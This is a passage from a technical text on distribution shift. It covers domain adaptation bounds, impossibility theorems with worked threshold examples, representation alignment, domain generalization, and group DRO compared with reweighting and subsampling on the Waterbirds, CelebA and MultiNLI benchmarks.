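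$$\epsilon_T(h)\le \hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where $n_T$ now counts unlabelled target examples. With 5,000 examples from each domain and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.04, against 9.7 for the H∆H bound. It contains no VC dimension because it concerns a single pair of classifiers, measured on examples that did not train the critic.

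Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on image benchmarks that included satellite photographs, drawings and household objects. They report that it held in almost every case and stayed below 1 even where accuracy fell by 70 percentage points. The few violations involved one type of learned representation. Methods that only estimate target accuracy were about right on average but tended to overestimate it, especially under large shifts.

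The bound depends on the assumption about the critic, and Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, sampling error aside, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that a network's features are usually rich enough for some simple critic's disagreement with the network to rise at least as much on the new domain as the network's error does. The assumption fails for the two-rule class. The most unfavourable critic for the ground rule is the shape rule, which gives a limit of 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58, but the true error is 0.90. Neither rule labels the animals perfectly, so neither can reveal all of the ground rule's mistakes.

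Later papers examine weaknesses in the bound. *ODD* (2025) adds a term that accounts for changes in the labelling function between domains and is zero when the function stays the same. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) studies the losses used to train the critic. If a loss is inconsistent, optimising it may not maximise the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data, and a critic that falls short of the maximum makes the bound too low.

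Theorists also continue to refine the older form. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that source and target error differ by at most the discrepancy plus $\lambda$, in either direction, so a small value also limits how much better a model can do on the target. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) removes one of the additive terms. It asks for a classifier $h$ whose disagreement with every candidate $f$ on the target inputs is at most the source error of $f$ plus a small $\eta$. A learner can check this condition with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Taking $f$ to be the ideal joint classifier $h^*$, the triangle inequality gives

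$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h^*)+\eta=\lambda+\eta.$$

The source error of $h$ has dropped out of the limit, but $\lambda$ has not, and measuring it still takes target labels.

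## How to tell when adaptation cannot be guaranteed

The additive bounds on target error contain a term, such as $\lambda$, that a developer cannot measure without target labels. A better algorithm might avoid that term, for instance by using the unlabelled target data to choose a classifier as well as to measure a distance. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) what any algorithm can guarantee from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small H∆H-divergence between the input distributions, and a small $\lambda$.

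A combination of assumptions suffices if some learner, given enough data, comes within any chosen tolerance of the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ on every target that the assumptions allow. Small divergence and small $\lambda$ together suffice, and ERM on the source is enough. The lowest source error in the class is at most $\lambda$, so with a large sample ERM's source error is about $\lambda$ or less, and the bound then limits the target error to about $2\lambda + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. Both assumptions are necessary, because if either is dropped, every learner fails on some target, even under covariate shift.

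### Fifty points in each domain

Suppose 100 points on a line are numbered from 0 to 99. The source distribution is uniform over the 50 odd points and the target distribution is uniform over the 50 even points. All odd points have label 0, and all even points have label 1. Each classifier has a threshold position and assigns label 1 to points left of it and label 0 to points at or to the right of it.

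Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no input has two different labels. The divergence is also small. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between them, and any stretch of the line contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Their disagreement rates on the two domains therefore differ by at most 1/50, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference, 2/50 = 0.04.

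Each domain has a perfect threshold, at the far left for the source and at the far right for the target. No threshold does well on both. Moving it to the right corrects one target point and then spoils one source point, over and over, so the sum of the two errors never falls below 49/50, and $\lambda = 0.98$. A threshold with no source errors can have at most one even point to its left, so it errs on at least 98 percent of the target. The bound gives 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 1 for such a threshold, and the one to the left of every point does have a target error of 1. (The paper states its version of these figures loosely, in terms of the spacing between points.)

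### Two targets that no learner can tell apart

Looking at the even points and choosing something other than a threshold fitted to the source does not help the learner. To show this, the proof compares two labelling functions, $g$ and $g'$. Both label the odd points 0, in agreement with the source data, but they differ on the even points, which $g$ labels 1 and $g'$ labels 0. Covariate shift holds under both functions, and the divergence is 0.04 in both cases because it depends only on the inputs.

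The learner's data have the same distribution whichever function is true. Suppose it outputs a classifier $h$. Every even point where $h$ answers 0 is an error under $g$, and every even point where it answers 1 is an error under $g'$, so

$$\epsilon_{g}(h)+\epsilon_{g'}(h)=1.$$

At least one of these errors is ½ or more, but which one can depend on the random samples the learner receives. If the error under $g$ is at least ½ with probability at least ½, let $g$ be the true labelling; otherwise, let it be $g'$. Either way, the learner has a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, even though the class contains a perfect classifier for that target. Larger samples don't help, because they come from the same distributions in both cases. Only an assumption about labels can separate the two functions. For example, $\lambda$ is zero under $g'$, so a developer who knew that $\lambda$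 was small could rule out $g$.

### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

One way to use the target inputs is to weight the source examples so that they resemble the target. Under covariate shift, if the source density $p_S$ is positive wherever the target density $p_T$ is, this is exactly right in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

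Ben-David and colleagues give two examples in which the same reweighting has opposite effects. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, so reweighting multiplies the weight of source examples in that range by ten and sets all other weights to zero.

The classifiers are again thresholds. On the unweighted source, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth. After reweighting, only examples with label 1 remain, so the best threshold is 1 and the classifier predicts 1 everywhere. Whether this is an improvement depends on the target labels, which the learner does not have.

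| True label throughout the target | $\lambda$ | Divergence | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |

Covariate shift fails when the target label is 0, because source inputs in the same stretch have label 1. Interleaving the points restores covariate shift, but reweighting can still fail. Suppose the last tenth contains only odd points in the source and only even points in the target, so that no input has two labels. A method that matches the two samples on intervals, as Mansour and colleagues' does for thresholds, still moves the weight to the neighbouring source points with label 1, and the target error still goes from 0 to 1. The identity above does not apply here because the source density is zero at the target points.

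The interleaved pair also proves that small $\lambda$ and covariate shift do not guarantee adaptation without small divergence. Shortening the last stretch makes $\lambda$ arbitrarily small, but the two targets remain indistinguishable.

### How much data it takes when the domains overlap

In all these examples, the source never produces the inputs on which the target depends. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, remarks that failure is unsurprising in such cases. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved a result that avoids this weakness, since every input's source probability is at least half its target probability.

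In one example, half of $N$ possible inputs have label 1 and the other half have label 0. The source is uniform over all the inputs, and the target is uniform over one of the halves. Every target input therefore has the same label, so the learner only has to choose between answering 0 everywhere and answering 1 everywhere. One labelled target example would be enough to decide. The H∆H-divergence for these two classifiers is zero because they disagree on every input in both domains. But each is wrong on half of the source, so $\lambda$ is ½.

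Without target labels, the learner can discover the answer only if some input turns up in both samples. Until then, the target sample is as likely to come from one half as from the other. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, because repeats become likely at around the square root of the number of possibilities. If the tolerance and the permitted probability of failure add up to ¼, the two samples together must contain at least

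$$\sqrt{N\ln 2}-1$$

examples. There are $2^{100}$ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, for which this comes to about $9\times10^{14}$ examples. Assuming that labels change gradually reduces the number, but not enough. If the labelling function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in a cube of dimension $k$, then $(L+1)^k$ takes the place of $N$. With $L=9$ in 20 dimensions, the learner still needs about 8 billion examples.

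Unlabelled target data can still be necessary. In an example from Urner, the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line have labels 1, 0 and 1, and the source gives each a probability of one third. No linear classifier labels all three correctly. The target contains only 0 and one of the two ends, each with probability ½. A linear classifier chosen from source data alone therefore has an error of at least ½ on one of the two possible targets. A few unlabelled target examples show which end occurs. The learner can then discard the source examples at the other end and fit the remaining two points perfectly.

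Ben-David and Urner's algorithm for finite domains drops every source example whose input is absent from the unlabelled target sample, then applies ERM to the rest. If the class contains a perfect target classifier, the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension and on how well the source covers the target, but not on the number of possible inputs, $N$. The unlabelled sample must still grow slightly faster than $N$. The method is therefore useful when unlabelled data are very easy to collect and $N is small, but not for images, where $N$ is too large.

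### Aligned representations

Deep learning researchers have also used unlabelled target data to train a representation in which the source and target domains look alike, together with a classifier that has low source error. This reduces two of the three terms in the bound, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the third term, $\lambda$, can rise at the same time.

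In their example, source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs are uniform from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 is perfect on both domains, so $\lambda$ is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ contains intervals. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, so no classifier can distinguish them. But the label is now 1 on the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so a classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

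In that example, both labels are equally common in each domain. Adaptation can also fail when label proportions differ between domains. Suppose half of the source examples and 90 percent of the target examples have label 1. On a perfectly aligned representation, any classifier predicts label 1 for the same fraction $r$ of inputs in both domains. Its source error is at least $|r-0.5|$ and its target error is at least $|0.9-r|$, so the two add up to at least 0.40. A classifier with a source error of 0.02 therefore has a target error of at least 0.38.

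Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers partial alignment. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Write $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ for the label distributions and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ for the distributions of the representation. If the labels differ at least as much as the representations do, then

$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

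The right-hand side grows as training makes the representations more alike. The bound is often loose. It gives about 0.07 in the example just worked through, where counting gives 0.40, and it gives zero in the shifted-intervals example.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns features that a second network cannot use to tell the domains apart. They transferred digit classifiers between three image collections with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving, so a developer who watched only source accuracy would have trained for too long. The decline fits the theory, but four transfers with small networks from 2019 are not enough to rule out other causes.

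One remedy is to correct the class proportions before aligning the domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves guarantees for the target, assuming that the representation has the same distribution within each class in both domains, though class proportions may differ. Adding estimated class weights improved three existing alignment methods, especially when the proportions differed greatly. The shifted intervals violate the assumption because each class occupies a different half in each domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that exact alignment is often too strict a goal, and bases its bound on how far the source covers the target.

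### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. Labels that alternate from one point to the next are contrived, and nobody chooses a hospital's patients to defeat a particular algorithm. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead treats the source, the target and the labelling function as a random draw and measures a learner by its average target error. If $g'$ had a probability of 99 percent for the interleaved points, a learner that gave each target point the label of its neighbours would have an average error of 1 percent.

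The reply is fair, but it still assumes the 99 percent figure, which cannot come from the data because they are equally likely under $g$ and $g'$. The theorems show that low target error always depends on some belief about target labels that unlabelled data cannot confirm. Several such beliefs are precise enough to use in proofs.

The most direct is that classifiers with low source error also have low target error. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) expresses this through a weak modulus of transfer,

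$$\delta(e)=\sup\{\mathcal{E}_T(h): h\in\mathcal H,\ \mathcal{E}_S(h)\le e\},$$

the largest excess target error among classifiers whose excess source error is at most $e$. If $\delta(e)$ shrinks to zero with $e$, enough source data is sufficient. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent is a special case, in which $\delta(e)\le (Ce)^{1/\rho}$. For the interleaved points under $g$, $\delta(0)$ is 1.

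Other guarantees combine covariate shift with a stronger assumption. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists overlap between the input distributions or a known parametric form for the labelling function. Ben-David and Urner proved that overlap alone may require impossible amounts of data, so a further assumption about labels is needed. Urner assumes that boundaries between classes run mostly through regions with few inputs. If the source also has a fair share of examples in every box where the target has them, a learner can give each target input the label of its nearest source example. When labels are noisy, the guaranteed error is up to twice the lowest possible error, plus terms for how often the assumption fails and for limited data. The data term falls as $m^{-1/(k+1)}$ with $m$ source examples in $k$ dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving this term takes about two million times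 as much data.

Stronger smoothness assumptions give more usable numbers. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) analyses a method that labels the target inputs with a source-trained model and then learns from those labels. For one standard degree of smoothness, the error from using these labels is negligible once the number of target inputs exceeds roughly the two-thirds power of the effective number of source examples. That effective number is smaller when the shift is harder. With a million effective source examples, the method would need about 10,000 target inputs, constants aside. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) constructs linear problems in which no amount of unlabelled target data can replace labelled data, because the unlabelled data have the same distribution for every candidate solution.

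In a 2012 lecture, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David said it was an open question which of these assumptions make sense in practice. The later theorems give developers more assumptions to choose from, but developers still need knowledge of the task to choose among them.

### Domain generalization

When the learner has no target data, not even unlabeled inputs, impossibility can be proved without interleaving. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider diagnostic models built at well-funded hospitals for use in rural areas. If the observed populations are all identical and the rural population is very different, a model's success at the hospitals gives little reason to expect success in rural areas.

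They therefore prove a relative guarantee. On any target, the learned model's error can be only slightly more than the highest error there among classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ that have error at most $\beta$ on each source. In the example of cows and camels with $\beta = 0.20$, both rules meet this condition, because neither errs on more than 20 percent of either source. If the ground rule errs on 90 percent of a target, the guarantee permits the learned model an error of 0.90 there. The guarantee is this weak because the two sources do not rule out the ground rule.

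If some classifier has an error of at most $\alpha<\beta$ on all $k$ sources, the number of labelled examples this takes in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(v+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension and $\delta$ is again the probability of failure. Also keeping classifiers that exceed $\beta$ on a fraction $\gamma$ of the sources replaces $k$ with $1/\gamma$. For 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma=0.05$, the requirement falls fifty-fold, at the price of a weaker promise, because more classifiers survive. A small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the worst-case number of source examples at all. It begins to help only when it is nearly large enough to learn from on its own.

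Absolute guarantees need an assumption that relates new domains to old ones. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same distribution over domains, and characterise how many domains the learner must see. A developer deploying a model at a hospital in a new country may not be able to justify that assumption. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that performance on observed domains need not carry over uniformly to new ones, because the relevant VC dimension can be infinite. It recovers a guarantee for linear predictors by assuming that the inputs in each class are Gaussian, with a covariance that differs between domains only in scale. Another common condition is that the training domains are numerous and diverse enough, which *Why Domain Generalization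 Fail?* (2025) considers impractical.

Every training objective for unseen domains depends on an assumption about which target domains the model will face. In ERM, group DRO and REx, this assumption is the choice of uncertainty set. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain, which helps if that classifier is also optimal in the target domain.

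### Checks before training

1. Write down a second labelling of the target that fits all the available data, and ask someone who knows the field why it is wrong. If the only answer is that it seems unlikely, the guarantee is no stronger than that judgement.
2. Train a domain classifier, and inspect the target examples it identifies with near certainty. The source may contain nothing like them.
3. Look for a reason to expect a small $\lambda$ in the representation the model will use. Covariate shift in the raw inputs is not such a reason.
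4. Estimate the target's class proportions before aligning representations. If they differ from the source's, correct for them first.
5. Train with and without reweighting, and count how often the two models disagree on target inputs. In the threshold example they disagree on all of them, and only target labels can show which model is right.
6. Label some target examples if at all possible. With 200 chosen at random, the true error of a model fixed beforehand is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 9 percentage points above its measured error, whatever the shift.
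7. If no target data exist, describe the targets that the objective covers, and then one plausible target that it does not.

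## How to train for the worst labelled group

When every training example carries a group label, a developer can describe the possible targets as mixtures of the groups in unknown proportions. Group DRO trains for all of these mixtures at once. Its uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g} q_g=1\Big\},$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $R_g(\theta)$ is the model's risk on it. As with the mixtures of sources discussed earlier, the risk of a mixture is the weighted sum $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, which is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimises $\max_g R_g(\theta)$. Training uses the average loss on each group's examples in place of its true risk.

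The result depends heavily on the choice of groups. In the cow and camel example, a learner that used sources A and B as its two groups chose the ground rule. Suppose the developer instead groups the photographs by animal and ground. The ground rule gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group risk is 1. The shape rule gets 20 percent of photographs wrong in each of the four groups, provided its error rate is the same for cows and camels, so group DRO now chooses the shape rule.

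### What the worst group guarantees

If the target $T$ is a mixture of the training groups, its risk is one of the weighted sums above, so

$$R_T(\theta)\le \max_g R_g(\theta).$$

This bound has no divergence term and no $\lambda$ because it makes the strong assumption that only the proportions of the groups can change, while the distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays the same. We cannot confirm from unlabelled target data that the labelling within each group stays the same.

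A target that is only close to a mixture adds one term. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between $T$ and the nearest mixture $Q$, measured on inputs and labels together, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then the average, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds $t$. Each of these probabilities differs by at most $\tau$ between $T$ and $Q$, so

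$$R_T(\theta)\le R_Q(\theta)+\tau\le \max_g R_g(\theta)+\tau.$$

If the groups are again A and B, and the usual pairing of animal and ground holds for 10 percent of the target photographs, the nearest mixture is B itself, where the pairing holds for 85 percent. This gives $\tau=0.75$. The limit on the ground rule's error is then 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90, which equals its actual error. If the groups are instead the four combinations of animal and ground, the same target is a mixture of them, so $\tau$ is zero and the limit on the shape rule's error is 0.20.

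Ben-David and colleagues' combined bound compares the target with a mixture of the sources whose weights the developer has to choose. If she chooses the target's proportions, the divergence is zero and $\gamma_\alpha$ is twice the lowest target error in the class. Ignoring sampling terms, the bound is then five times that error. With these weights, her learner may do much better than the bound, and better than group DRO. On a target where the pairing holds for 95 percent of photographs, it would pick the ground rule and err on 5 percent, while group DRO would still pick the shape rule and err on 20 percent. A developer should therefore weight the groups by the target's proportions if she knows them, and use group DRO if she doesn't.

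### The algorithm

The worst group can change from one training step to the next. An earlier algorithm for group DRO always trained on whichever group had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts the weights gradually. All weights start equal, and training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example from it.
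2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, with the learning rate multiplied by the group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, which can update the weights of several groups at once. Suppose two groups have weights (0.5, 0.5) and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, with a step size of 0.5. The multiplied weights are $0.5e^{0.1}\approx 0.553$ and $0.5e^{0.5}\approx 0.824$. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about (0.40, 0.60). The next gradient step counts the second group about 1.5 times as much as the first.

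If the losses never changed, ten such updates would leave the second group with 98 percent of the weight. Usually its loss falls as the model trains on it, and the weights settle once the losses are about equal. Because each update multiplies the previous weight, a group's weight reflects the sum of its past losses. A group with high losses early in training therefore keeps a large weight until the other groups' total losses catch up. The method takes less than 5 percent more time than ordinary training.

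Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Its worst-group risk exceeds the lowest possible value by an expected amount of at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\big)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ bound the size of the parameters, the slope of the loss and the loss itself. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 153,000 steps. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so for networks the evidence that the algorithm works is experimental. The proof also assumes that every example is a fresh draw from its group. Training usually goes through the same examples many times, and then the algorithm can only minimise the worst group's training loss.

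### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that later researchers have often reused. They built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. About 24 percent of the women in the training set are blond but only 2 percent of the men, so a model can use gender as a clue. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Of the pairs with one of these words there, 76 percent are contradictions, compared with 30 percent of the rest.

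| Dataset | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background (4) | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Hair colour and gender (4) | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Relation and negation (6) | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed sentences with a negation |

They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and the pretrained language model BERT on the sentences, each with ERM and with group DRO. First they used standard settings and trained until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Then they repeated the comparison with a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, and again with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data (epochs). The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

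| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points with strong regularization but did not change it without. Under strong regularization, average accuracy was only slightly lower with group DRO, at 93.5 percent compared with 95.8 for ERM. The need for strong regularization is less clear on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points even with standard settings. Strong regularization also made ERM worse, which widens the gap between the two methods. Group DRO's best result exceeds ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds,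 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

### Why zero training loss removes the difference

A network with zero training loss is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. When all the losses are close to zero, the factors $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$ are close to one, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients vanish. On CelebA, both methods reached at least 99.9 percent training accuracy on the worst group, which left group DRO nothing to improve. Accuracy on that group was 59 points lower on the test data, at 41.1 percent, because the network had memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise others.

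Strong regularization prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to misclassify some. Blond men make up less than 1 percent of the training set, and ERM can misclassify all of them while barely lowering its average accuracy. With strong regularization, worst-group training accuracy was 40.4 percent for ERM and 93.4 percent for group DRO. Regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so group DRO kept most of its advantage on the test set.

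The penalty has to be much stronger than usual. The standard coefficient for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, but Sagawa and colleagues used 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. For BERT on MultiNLI, they tried seven coefficients between 0.01 and 10 and none helped, but stopping training after three epochs did.

### Allowing for small groups

Even a regularized model overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on the number of examples $n_g$ in the group:

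$$\min_\theta\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the group's average training loss, and the developer tunes the constant $C$. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 examples of the largest group. Training therefore keeps favouring the small group until its loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. In ERM the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, which would not affect the trained model.

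The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were more even, it added only 1.1 points to worst-group accuracy. Setting $C$ too high does harm. At $C=4$, the small groups on Waterbirds improved at the expense of the large ones.

### Fixed weights

A simpler remedy is to choose the weights once, before training. Upweighting gives each group the same total weight, usually by drawing training examples from every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods over a range of penalties and stopping times and obtained these worst-group accuracies:

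| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Upweighting captured most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Weighting the groups equally counts each entailed sentence with a negation about 23 times as much as an average example, however hard it is to classify. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the worse result to training that concentrated on this rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO would have reduced the group's weight once its loss fell below the other groups' losses.

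Better fixed weights might close the gap. If the loss is convex, and the parameters and the weights each range over a closed, bounded and convex set, then some fixed weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. Finding that weighting is as hard as solving the group DRO problem, though. For a non-convex loss it may not exist. A simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two groups and three possible models:

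| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |

Group DRO should choose the compromise, whose worst loss is 0.6. For any fixed weights, the compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6, while the better of the other two models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the compromise optimal. Randomization could help, since tossing a coin between the first and second models gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both groups.

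### When the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) raise a broader objection in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They prove that, under certain conditions, every method that trains on a weighted average of losses ends up with the same model as ERM, even if the weights change during training.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step is

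$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Whatever the weights $q_i^{(t)}$, each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change since the start is a linear combination of $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all $n$ labels. Any method that drives the training loss to zero must converge to that solution. The weights therefore affect how the parameters change during training, but not their final values. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

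The result extends to very wide neural networks, whose training behaves almost like that of a linear model. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far from its boundary as possible. That classifier does not depend on the weights either. Light regularization does not help either. For a wide network with squared loss, if the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. To change the predictions substantially, the penalty has to be strong enough to keep the training loss well above zero.

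This explains the identical results on CelebA and is consistent with the large differences under strong regularization. The theorems do not cover early stopping or strong penalties, where Sagawa and colleagues found their gains, so they do not show that group DRO is useless. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the exception for early stopping, but reply that even with it, such methods rarely improved on ERM in realistic tasks in the benchmarks of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and of Koh and colleagues.

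### Discarding data

Removing examples does change the model that training produces, because there is then different data to fit. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with subsampling, which cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images, and on CelebA about 3 percent of the data. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the model must recognise toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. For every method they tried 50 combinations of settings and ran each five times. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

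| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Upweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO differed significantly from the two balancing methods only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7 percent of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the model has to learn other features from the rest, and subsampling discards about 96 percent of the data to remove a mild correlation.

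The ERM row may matter more than the comparison with balancing. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO beat tuned ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. In the table, the gaps are 1.6 and 7.2 points. Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the learning rate and batch size, and picked the settings and stopping time with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Much of group DRO's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from differences in tuning, although the 10-point advantage on MultiNLI remained.

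Subsampling is also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 10.3 for group DRO, which fits the argument about where training ends up. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when the features have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common, discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier. A large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these can pull the boundary in its favour.

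### Retraining the last layer

Balancing and group DRO both train the whole network for robustness. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training often learns the right features and fails mainly because the last layer combines them badly. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on normal images and on images with a plain grey background.

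| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 percent | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 percent | 38.4 | 94.0 |

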